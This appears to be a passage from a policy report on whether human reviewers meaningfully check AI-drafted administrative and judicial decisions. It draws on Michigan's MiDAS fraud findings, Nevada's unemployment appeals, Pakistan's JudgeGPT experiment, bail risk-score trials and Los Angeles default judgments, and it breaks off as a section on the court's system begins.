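A related Home Office tool recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The department says it dropped the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it saved time. Privacy International disputes this, because a law firm received a Home Office letter in May 2024 that referred to an automated recommendation in a client's case.

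Draft rulings create the same imbalance even if nobody intends it, because a reviewer can approve a draft with one click but must rewrite the reasons to change the outcome, and perhaps explain the delay to a supervisor. An outsider can see this by sitting with a reviewer and counting the steps for each choice. An outsider can also check whether the system asks for reasons only when a reviewer rejects a draft. If it does, careful and careless approvals leave identical records, and the agency cannot later prove that anyone thought about the case.

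### The reviewer does not know why

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer examination, and nationality was one of the criteria. In 2021 Amnesty International reported that the officials who examined a selected application received no information about why the model had given it a high score.

An official in that position can search the whole file for an unnamed problem or treat the score itself as evidence that one exists. The second option is much quicker, and it makes a missing signature or a gap in the receipts look like the problem the model detected. Officials also had no chance to object to the use of nationality when they could not see that it had raised a family's score. The tax authority later abandoned the model. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the wider scandal, which also involved extremely harsh repayment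 rules.

Laboratory research supports the idea that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Kazim and Tomlinson describe work by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that automation bias can arise even when people have only one task, especially if verifying the machine's answer is complicated. Mental workload also seems to affect deference separately from trust. A referee who distrusts a risk score may still follow it on a busy day because checking it would take too long.

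Explanations may help reviewers less than one would expect. In one set of experiments that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Reviewers do benefit from being able to check the reason against the record, but their ability to do this depends heavily on how the system displays the information.

Decision letters often show that review has become a formality. Van Terheyden became suspicious of Cigna because his refusal letter was so vague. A reviewer who knows only that a claim scored badly has nothing specific to write, so the letter uses phrases that would fit any claimant. An auditor can take twenty refusals and look in each for a fact that could only have come from that person's file. This test is less useful for AI-drafted letters, because a language model can produce specific-sounding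 reasons for a decision that nobody checked. For those letters, the auditor has to check what the reviewer's screen showed before the decision.

### Errors are rare or look plausible

A referee who reads ten drafts a week from a system that gets one in fifty wrong will receive, on average, one wrong draft every five weeks. Between those drafts, careful checking only confirms that the system was right, so the referee's attention is very likely to drift.

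*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, May 2026) describes this drift, drawing on Spatola's own research in social psychology. Tools that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them deliberate, were associated with growing reliance. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. But it suggests that a pilot lasting a few weeks, with reviewers who are new to the tool and curious about it, will overestimate how well they will check the tool's output in the second year.

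*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on whether professionals correct a mistake in plain view, and whether it matters if they are told an AI made it. The researchers recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it fell from the fair one.

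| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 when 8 was fair | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 when 2 was fair | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When a proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark if they believed the proposal came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label. This figure refers to the size of the error, not the number of errors teachers missed. For marks that were too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis found that the label mattered significantly more for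 harsh marks.

Much of the error survived under either label, which is the more worrying result for anyone designing a review. The proposed marks were three points off, and teachers could work out the fair mark from the list with simple arithmetic. Yet those who thought they were checking a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark when the proposal was harsh, and 1.9 when it was lenient. People clearly move toward a proposed number, whoever proposed it, though some of these teachers may also have had other reasons, such as reluctance to fail a student.

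Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred more to harsh AI marks, although the differences between the groups were uncertain. This should concern an agency that plans to assign reviews to its most enthusiastic AI users. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the deference to a belief in the AI's competence, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithmic ones in both scenarios.

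Each teacher marked one exercise, without time pressure. Every proposal was wrong, so the experiment cannot show what happens when errors are rare. Its findings about marking also don't apply directly to legal decisions. If the same pattern held for benefits decisions, wrongful refusals would be the errors most likely to go uncorrected.

In three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, summarized by Kazim and Tomlinson, a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts with the help of a predicted performance score. Contrary to other evidence of deference to AI, participants were no more likely to follow the score when they believed an algorithm had produced it, and civil servants, who took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, were less likely to. But in one of the studies, participants followed a low score significantly more often when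 the teacher had a Moroccan name instead of a Dutch one. An error that confirms what a reviewer already half believes looks plausible, so reviewers who share that belief will not correct it.

Reviewers' corrections can indicate whether review has become a formality. If a year of changes consists of dates, spelling and the names of parties, while claimants keep winning appeals over evidence that the drafts did not address, reviewers are catching only the mistakes that are obvious from reading the draft.

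### Everyone assumes that someone else has checked

In 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings after the parties noticed invented quotations, allegations that nobody had made and cases with misstated outcomes. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, both judges said that the rulings had gone out without their chambers' usual review. A law student working as an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. The R Street Institute presents both incidents as examples of automation bias, but the judges' accounts suggest that the missed review is a simpler explanation.

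On those accounts, the failure was that nobody checked the drafts, rather than that a reviewer trusted them too much. This is particularly likely in a judge's office, where the intern expects the clerk to verify the citations, the clerk expects the judge to read the draft, and the judge receives a polished document and assumes that both have done their work. Adding reviewers can make the problem worse, since each new one gives the others another reason to check less carefully.

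Review can also become a formality when the reviewer relies on someone in another office to have done the checking. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on nonexistent cases. One side's lawyer had apparently drafted it, as American judges often ask the winning side to do. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out in 2025. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft relies on the lawyer's professional duty to cite real cases, which is usually safe, but not if the lawyer is relying on a machine without the judge's knowledge.

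The Quebec award that a court reportedly set aside in 2026 is a weaker example, because the arbitrator had used the AI himself. That failure looks more like an arbitrator delegating his judgment than a misunderstanding about who was checking.

The same misunderstanding can arise when review has several layers. With the AI Arbitrator, for instance, a small builder without a lawyer may skim the case summary and expect the human arbitrator to read the exhibits, while the arbitrator takes the builder's silence about the summary as confirmation that it is right.

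An outsider can find checks that nobody did by asking each person who handled a draft what exactly they checked, before they hear the others' answers. If everyone says "I reviewed it" and nobody says "I opened the cited cases", probably nobody opened them. A sign-off form with separate signatures for the citations, the exhibits and the calculation makes such gaps visible, whereas a single box marked "reviewed" hides them.

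### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

Few agencies have ever published error rates for the same kind of decision with and without a person involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency did so after its disastrous use of a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

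The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The computer had started the other 22,589 and then referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. A figure of 93% still circulates, but it comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered.

Cases with an investigator were therefore upheld much more often, but this does not show that the investigators made the whole difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, and the ones it referred may have been stronger or different in other ways. The agency also said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money.

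The 44% is more instructive, because it represents close to 10,000 fraud findings that were reversed even though an investigator had handled them. The agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the first 6,872 of these reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would seem to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. In another 15%, the agency had since reached the claimant and learned something new.

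Most of these errors came from the agency's own practice of averaging, not from tired investigators approving whatever the screen showed. An investigator who applied the averaging faithfully would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer, so more time per file would not have helped much. A reviewer can catch a departure from the rules, but seldom a bad rule that both the reviewer and the machine have to follow. An outsider could have noticed the problem by asking what information the investigator had that the computer lacked. Weekly pay records or a conversation with the claimant would have been a good answer.

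As a rough comparison, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions they heard in the year to September 2016. People tend to appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and they often bring new evidence, so that rate is a poor guide to ordinary decisions. But it suggests the agency had trouble getting decisions right with or without MiDAS.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases in August 2015 and now requires trained staff to make any finding of fraud. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023), the agency announced a replacement for MiDAS. Its *MiUI Unemployment Update* reports that the tax part of the new system is running and that the benefits part is scheduled for later in 2026.

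### Why a low override rate is not proof

A low rate of disagreement doesn't by itself show that review has become a formality. A referee who changes only 2% of the drafts may still be checking each one carefully.

A low override rate may not mean that review has become a formality. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 drafts. In the first, 20 drafts are wrong and the referees correct all of them. In the second, 200 are wrong and the referees correct 20. Neither office changes a correct draft. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first issues no wrong rulings and the second issues 180. To distinguish the two offices, we would also need to know how many drafts were wrong to begin with.

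The Utah researchers also could not say what share of applications deserved approval, so a first-time approval rate of 93% did not by itself show that judges were careless. Officers who know that a judge will read their statement may drop weak applications before filing them, an effect of review that denials do not capture. A developer who tests an AI system against earlier rejections may raise its approval rate in much the same way, although the system itself does not hold back weak drafts out of fear of the reviewer.

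Differences between reviewers are more revealing. Some Utah judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than colleagues in the same district, and some took seven times as long. Judges there generally work in shifts, and if the applications arriving on each shift are broadly similar, gaps that large mean the outcome depends partly on who is on duty. An agency that assigns files at random can compare its referees in the same way, without knowing which drafts were right.

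In extreme cases, review time alone can show that nobody is reading the files. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too short to read a file. This would have been clear even if Cigna's list had been perfect, when a careful doctor would have agreed with every refusal and the override rate would have been zero.

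## Choosing cases a person can check, and allowing the time

Extra time helps a reviewer only if the file contains enough information to find the mistake, and in many of Michigan's fraud cases it did not. An agency therefore needs to choose which questions an AI system may draft decisions on before it works out how long a reviewer needs.

### Four conditions for a checkable case

Review works best when checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. A referee might take an hour to search a 300-page file for evidence of a cut in working hours, but only seconds to confirm that the pay slip on page 212 shows the cut. If a referee can only check a draft by redoing the work, a real review saves the agency no time.

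The record should also be closed, with everything the decision may rest on already in the file. The reviewer can then trace each finding to an exhibit and check the exhibit list for any the draft leaves out. The AI Arbitrator's documents-only cases have closed records. The law can still change, since a higher court may rule on the point the day before the decision goes out.

A decision is easier to check if it splits into parts that the reviewer can test separately. If a worker left her job after her hours changed, the reviewer can use her pay slips to check how many hours she worked before and after the change. Whether it was reasonable for her to leave can't be looked up in the same way, but the reviewer can test some of the facts that bear on it.

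Finally, the reviewer should have relevant information that the system lacks. Otherwise both are applying the same rules to the same papers, and review can correct only slips. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts. They explain that a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that the recorded data omit, which can improve a prediction, but is also exposed to demeanor, fatigue and other influences that they class as noise. Meeting the claimant therefore helps only if it reveals something that matters to the decision.

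A limitation date, the deadline for bringing a claim, meets most of these conditions. Suppose the law allows six years from a missed payment, the builder missed a payment on 3 March 2020, and the subcontractor filed on 10 March 2026. The AI proposes dismissing the claim as a week late. The reviewer opens the invoice, checks the filing stamp, reads the statute and counts the time, which might take five minutes. The most likely serious mistake is leaving out a relevant fact, such as a letter in which the builder acknowledged the debt, because an acknowledgment restarts the clock in many legal systems. A short list of the events that pause or restart the clock would let the reviewer look for each one. The reviewer seldom knows anything extra about a date, so a clerk or a second program could do most of this check as well as a judge.

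A witness's credibility is much harder to review. The warehouse worker says her manager told her the lost hours would never come back, and the manager denies it. A referee who attended the hearing already has a view. Anyone else would have to listen to the recording, and by the end they would have decided the question themselves. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry from the state's employment department, includes assessing witnesses among the tasks that stay with referees. That is sensible but hard to carry out if the AI drafts a complete ruling, because a draft that refuses benefits on the ground that the cut in hours was temporary already depends on believing the manager. To leave credibility to the referee, the draft would have to set out what follows from each version of events.

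A judge can check only part of a proposed prison sentence, namely the range the statute permits, the list of earlier convictions and the credit for time already spent in custody. Nothing in the file shows whether 30 months is better than 24. The judge has to decide that by weighing the harm against the defendant's prospects. The Greek teachers drifted toward a wrong mark even with a list of correct answers in front of them, and a sentencing judge has no such list. It would be safer to let the system do the arithmetic and leave the length of the sentence blank for the judge to fill in.

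| Condition | Limitation date | Witness's credibility | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is quicker than deciding | Yes: open the documents and count | No, unless the reviewer was at the hearing | Only for the permitted range, earlier convictions and time served |
| The record is closed | Usually | Once the hearing is over | Often not: the defendant may still speak |
| The question splits into testable parts | Yes: start date, length, pauses, filing date | Partly: a document may contradict the witness | Partly: the final number does not split |
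| The reviewer has extra information | Seldom | Yes, after hearing the witness | Yes, after seeing the defendant |

Most cases raise several kinds of question. The worker's appeal, for example, depends partly on dates and hours and partly on whom to believe. An agency will therefore usually do better to sort the questions within a case than to label whole cases suitable or unsuitable.

### Older trials with risk scores

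Courts and child-welfare agencies gave their staff risk scores long before AI systems could draft rulings, and researchers have studied what the staff did with them. The scoring systems were simple, but these studies are among the few of real officials deciding real cases.

The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation on bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court employees in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit, which made the choice of cases practically random. The judge also had other information and could ignore the recommendation.

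Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. The judge clearly paid some attention to the score, but the share of wrong decisions did not change.

The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or released without cash someone who would not. They cannot tell how often the judge was wrong, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash would have behaved otherwise. But they can tell whether the printout changed the judge's error rate. Because chance decided who got the printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave if released without cash. That unknown share cancels out when the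 researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

Always following the recommendations would have produced worse results than the judge's decisions, mainly because it would have required cash from too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge therefore moved slightly toward weaker advice, with no measurable gain. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model would have done worse than the judge, but the model dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to current ones.

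A newer trial in four Utah counties resembles the review of AI drafts more closely, because the judges worked only from paper files. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history they chose to look up, and they heard no arguments from either side. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,855 cases. Judges' decisions differed from the assessment in about 58% of cases when they could not see it and about 52% when they could. In most of these disagreements, the assessment favored release and the judge required cash bail. The shift is about as large as in Wisconsin. These raw figures show that the assessment influenced judges, but not whether it improved their decisions.

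Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. One reason may be that the scores are not very accurate. In an earlier review they cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly speaking, given one person who will offend and one who will not, such a tool ranks the first as riskier 64–73% of the time. Judges have good reason to disagree with advice of that quality fairly often.

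The most encouraging example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. A tool combines hundreds of items of administrative data into one risk score, and county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a period when the tool displayed some wrong scores, and found that workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes later research on the same tool in which workers reduced racial bias by overriding its recommendations.

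The workers knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account. If a caller describes a minor worry about a family and the screen shows an extreme score, the mismatch is a reason to look again. A referee who sees only the AI's draft and the same documents gets no such warning. A wrong draft ruling also comes with reasons that make it look right, which a bare score does not. The Allegheny results show that people can reject faulty scores, but they are weak evidence that reviewers will reject errors in a well-written draft.

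### Pakistan's experiment with 1,559 judges

The largest experiment on judges and generative AI took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the national judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. Its answers cite the passages it found, which judges can open. Judges can consult JudgeGPT, but it does not propose an outcome in every case.

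The researchers randomly divided 1,559 volunteer judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, into three groups. One group of 1,197 got the tool and training in how to use it for judicial work. The training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments and repeated warnings to check the sources. Another 180 judges got the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. The first group was much larger because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to have the tool and the specific training.

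Judges who got the tool with specific training used it much more than those who got it with the general course. Compared with judges who had no access, those with the specific training logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts, while those with the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts.

The training also led judges to use the tool more for improving their own text and summarizing documents, and less for open legal questions. This moved them toward tasks that a person can check. A judge who asks for a clearer version of a paragraph knows what it is supposed to mean and can compare the two versions in a minute, while a judge who asks an open question about property law may have to do the research to check the answer. The judges were following the course's specific warning that open questions tend to produce invented answers.

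The judges did not always keep to bounded tasks. Across both groups with access, they used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information and about a fifth to have the tool carry out something they had already decided. In another fifth, they asked it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write a ruling without much direction. These last prompts are the concern under the rule against delegating judgment. Training appears to have moved judges toward deciding first and then instructing the tool.

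Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a district with median exposure, where about 20% of judges had both the tool and the specific training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Judges did not report working longer hours.

This estimate is less certain than the results on use. Court records are available only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts that had more judges in the first training class with districts that had fewer. That class began in March 2024, and the researchers had one year of records after that. The other two groups started their courses in February 2025, too late for these records, so the researchers cannot separate the tool's effect from the training's effect in the 6.3% estimate.

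The size of the increase is also surprising. If the other 80% of judges carried on as before, the trained 20% would each have to resolve about 31% more cases to account for it. By the fortieth week, the trained judges had each logged in nearly 60 times, about three times every two weeks. Perhaps those sessions were very productive, or the trained judges taught colleagues what they had learned. But I would not plan a court's staffing around the figure until a second year of records supports it.

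The researchers also checked whether quality fell. They collected about 4,000 rulings that judges had submitted through the course, and had a GPT model compare each judge's earlier and later work for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. The model rated the later ruling better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and specific training, against 42% for judges without the tool. Two experienced lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other. This is decent evidence about the writing, but it doesn't show whether the rulings got the facts right, because someone comparing two texts cannot spot an exhibit that neither mentions.

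### Why appeal rates are a weak measure of accuracy

Mehmood and colleagues checked the quality of the decisions mainly by looking at the appeal rate. It fell in districts with more trained judges, by about 0.15 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases for a typical difference in exposure. This is less than 1% of the average rate, and the statistical evidence for any fall is weak. The result makes a collapse in quality unlikely, but this check could easily miss a smaller decline.

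People appeal for many reasons besides a mistake in the ruling, and many people who receive a wrong ruling never appeal. Suppose a court issues 1,000 rulings, 60 of them wrong, and that 10% of people with a wrong ruling appeal, as do 3% of everyone else. The court would receive about 34 appeals. If the number of wrong rulings rose by a third, to 80, it would receive about 36. The court would be unlikely to distinguish so small an increase from normal year-to-year variation.

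The mix of cases can affect the appeal rate too. If a tool helps judges clear many simple, uncontested cases, appeals per 1,000 cases will fall even if the quality of difficult rulings hasn't changed. Well-written reasons may also persuade a losing party that an appeal is hopeless, whether or not the reasons are sound.

Even when someone appeals, the next court may not be allowed to correct the error. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, explains in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that a Nevada court cannot replace a referee's view of the facts with its own. If a referee adopts an invented fact from an AI draft, it could survive an appeal. Reversals by a higher court would be better evidence than the number of appeals, but in Pakistan they may take several years, and they too cover only cases that somebody chose to challenge.

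### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's system comes much closer than JudgeGPT to having a person approve a proposed outcome. A referee holds a hearing by video, and a Google system then reads the transcript and documents, applies Nevada law and drafts a ruling for the referee to sign or change. Claimants do not have to consent. The agency's plans also show that the case for AI drafting depends heavily on how many minutes it allows for review.

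Nevada officials have changed their estimates of how long it takes to decide an unemployment appeal with and without AI. In 2024, they said that an unaided decision took an average of three hours and that the AI could issue a ruling within five minutes (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). In May 2025, the department's chief information officer described a two-minute draft and three to five minutes of checking (Route Fifty, *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*). By March 2026, the estimates were five minutes for the draft, 10 to 30 minutes for review, and 10 minutes to several hours for an unaided decision (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*).

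The later figures are more believable, and under them the time saved depends on the case. The referee can do other work during the five minutes of drafting, so only reviewing the draft and starting over when it is no good take up the referee's time. If an unaided decision takes *u* minutes, review takes *r* minutes and the referee has to redo a share *p* of the drafts, the average time with AI is *r* + *p* × *u*. The agency saves time only when this is less than *u*. The table assumes that referees redo one draft in ten from scratch.

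| Appeal | Unaided decision | Review | Average with redone drafts | Result per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple, quick review | 10 min | 10 min | 11 min | 1 min lost |
| Very simple, slow review | 10 min | 30 min | 31 min | 21 min lost |
| Average, on the 2024 estimate | 180 min | 30 min | 48 min | 132 min saved |
| Complex, a full working day | 480 min | 30 min | 78 min | 402 min saved |

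With a 30-minute review, the agency saves time only on appeals that would otherwise take more than about 33 minutes. The average appeal takes about 73% less time, which is close to the reduction of "up to 75%" that Nevada DETR advertises but well short of the 97% cut that would come from replacing three hours with five minutes.

Almost all of the saving therefore comes from long cases, where half an hour of review is least convincing. A hearing can last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, that makes a transcript of about 45,000 words, which would take an average adult over three hours to read. In 30 minutes the referee could read about a sixth of it. Morgan Shah, also of Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo in 2024 that the savings the agency wants appear only if the review is "very cursory".

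The agency's best answer is that the referee was at the hearing. As its chief information officer told Route Fifty, referees "know what they're looking for". Many reviewers of AI drafts lack this advantage. A referee who remembers the worker describing her pay slips will notice if the draft ignores them, without reading the transcript. But memory fades, and Nevada's referees have 30 days to issue a decision. A referee who reviews the draft on the afternoon of the hearing is in a much better position than one who opens it three weeks and forty hearings later. The agency could make reviews considerably more accurate at no extra cost by scheduling them for the same day as the hearing.

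It should also set the review time separately for each file. For example, if a draft has six disputed findings and each takes three minutes to check against the exhibits, checking them takes 18 minutes. If the parties' written arguments take another 15 minutes to read, the referee needs 33 minutes before making any changes. When the estimate approaches the time needed to write the decision unaided, the referee should do that instead. A daily target based on the average case would defeat the purpose, because referees with long files would have to make up the extra time elsewhere.

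Under Nevada's contract with Google, the AI must produce rulings that state workers judge correct 90% of the time, though officials want the real figure to be a bit higher. At 90%, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts, and claimants who have lost their income would be relying on the referee to notice the mistakes. The standard also depends on how the workers judge. If they read the AI's ruling first and then ask whether it looks right, they may miss the same mistakes that referees will miss later.

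In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, says both faults are fixed.

One part of the plan could discourage referees from correcting mistakes. In 2024 Sewell told Gizmodo that when a referee disagrees with a draft and revises it, the department will investigate the discrepancy. The system's errors should be investigated, but if only disagreements lead to an investigation, a tired referee has another reason to sign the draft unchanged. Investigating a random sample of agreements as well would reduce that pressure and probably teach the department more.

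It is unclear how far the rollout has got. Disappointing accuracy had delayed the tool, but in March 2026 the department planned to start using it "in the coming weeks". By then it had spent $1.1 million of an expected $2.6 million. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in use. As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a launch date, a caseload or an error rate.

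In its 2025 award entry, months before the planned launch, the department reported faster decisions and "significantly improved" consistency but gave no figures for accuracy. That year, the chief information officer also linked the tool to the disappearance of the appeals backlog. But the backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 cases in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, when the department had only just agreed to the contract.

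### When review removes more errors than it adds

A review that takes enough time can still make decisions worse, because reviewers sometimes change drafts that were right. Review improves decisions only if reviewers correct more drafts than they spoil. This means *e* × *c* must exceed (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful-change rate. Equivalently, *c* / *w* must exceed (1 − *e*) / *e*, which is the number of right drafts for each wrong one. If nine drafts are right for every wrong one, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong draft as to spoil a right one.

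The table applies the rule to 1,000 drafts. The catch rates and wrongful-change rates are illustrative and do not come from any agency. The 10% error rate matches the minimum standard in Nevada's contract.

| Wrong drafts | Catch rate | Wrongful-change rate | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 2% | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 100 | 20% | 3% | 20 | 27 | 107 |
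| 20 | 60% | 2% | 12 | About 20 | About 28 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.5% | 12 | About 5 | About 13 |

When 100 drafts are wrong, careful reviewers reduce the number of wrong decisions to 58. Careless reviewers leave 107, seven more than if they had signed every draft unread. They wrongly change correct drafts at a rate only one percentage point higher than careful reviewers do, but they catch far fewer mistakes.

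When only 2% of drafts are wrong, the catch rate must be more than 49 times the wrongful-change rate for review to reduce errors. The reviewers who did well when 10% of drafts were wrong now do harm. If they spoil 2% of the good drafts, they would need to catch over 98% of the bad ones, and if they spoil 3%, even catching every bad one would not be enough.

Better drafting systems therefore change what an agency should ask of its reviewers. When 10% of drafts are wrong, reducing the wrongful-change rate by one percentage point does as much good as raising the catch rate by nine points. When 2% are wrong, it does as much good as raising the catch rate by 49 points. An agency with a very accurate system might require reviewers to name the exhibit or legal rule that contradicts a draft before they change it. This would prevent some mistaken changes, but it would also make disagreeing more work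 and could lower the catch rate, so the agency would have to test whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

Review can be worth having even when it slightly increases the total number of errors, if most corrections restore benefits to people who would otherwise miss the rent and most of the errors reviewers introduce are less serious. An agency can account for this by weighting each side of the rule by the harm involved. The law may also require a human decision even where review does more harm than good. The agency then has to get its reviewers to correct more errors or introduce fewer, or use AI for a narrower task than proposing outcomes.

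Review also takes time, about 333 hours for 1,000 drafts at 20 minutes each. The reviewers in the first row of the table prevent a net 42 wrong decisions, or one for about every 8 hours of review. Those in the last row prevent about 7, or one for roughly every 47 hours. Spending eight hours of a referee's time is reasonable if it spares someone months without income. Forty-seven hours is harder to justify if the agency could prevent more mistakes another way, for instance by sending reviewers only the drafts to which the system assigns the lowest confidence.

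The break-even rule compares review with no review. An agency that currently decides its cases by hand also has to compare reviewed AI drafts with its existing decisions. If Nevada's referees, working unaided, get 8% of appeals wrong, they make 80 errors per 1,000 appeals, and the 58 in the first row would be an improvement. If they get 4% wrong, the same system would add 18 wrong decisions per 1,000 appeals, however much time it saved. Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment modernization at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only after establishing that the tools are at least as good as a person. To do that, Nevada would need to know how often its referees are wrong without the tool, and would have to use test cases to measure how often they fix its wrong drafts and how often they make its correct drafts wrong.

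## Tying each proposed finding to the record

A reviewer can check a finding much faster if the draft quotes the passage it is based on. The quotation has to be genuine and has to support the finding, and software can check the first far more reliably than the second.

Stanford researchers and the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, designed a system around such quotations. The system, called the Default Assistant, checks lawsuits over unpaid debts.

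### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Suppose a bank gives up on collecting a credit card debt and sells it to a debt buyer, a company that collects such debts for profit. The debt buyer sues the cardholder. If the cardholder doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. In Los Angeles only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so usually nobody tells the court what is wrong with the company's papers.

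Since 2014, California law has barred courts from entering default judgments for debt buyers unless the buyer's papers prove facts such as who has owned the debt and how much the cardholder owed. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Practice and Procedure* (2017) proposed a special request form because courts across the state had entered many default judgments without the required proof.

The problem persisted in 2023. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt-buyer cases filed in 2023 and 2024 in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. The court should have refused judgment outright in 4% of them, for instance because the debt buyer had sued too late or left out essential evidence. It should have awarded less in 10% and required the debt buyer to amend its papers first in 32%. The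 court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year. If the sample is typical, it grants up to about 1,200 a year that it should refuse outright.

The court's research attorneys spend an estimated four minutes on each file. The researchers derived that figure from weekly staff hours and the weekly number of requests, not by timing anyone. A file averages about 55 pages, so an attorney would have to read about 14 pages a minute to finish it in four minutes. The law students who carried out the audit took 14 minutes per file.

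The audit's percentages are uncertain. Three students judged each file independently, and the audit used the majority answer. The students mostly agreed, but because most answers were "satisfied", they would often have agreed by chance. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only moderate on two of the requirements. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), covered 100 granted cases and found that 4% needed a lower award, compared with 10% in the later version.

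### How the system builds a recommendation

The Default Assistant collects its evidence before it writes anything:

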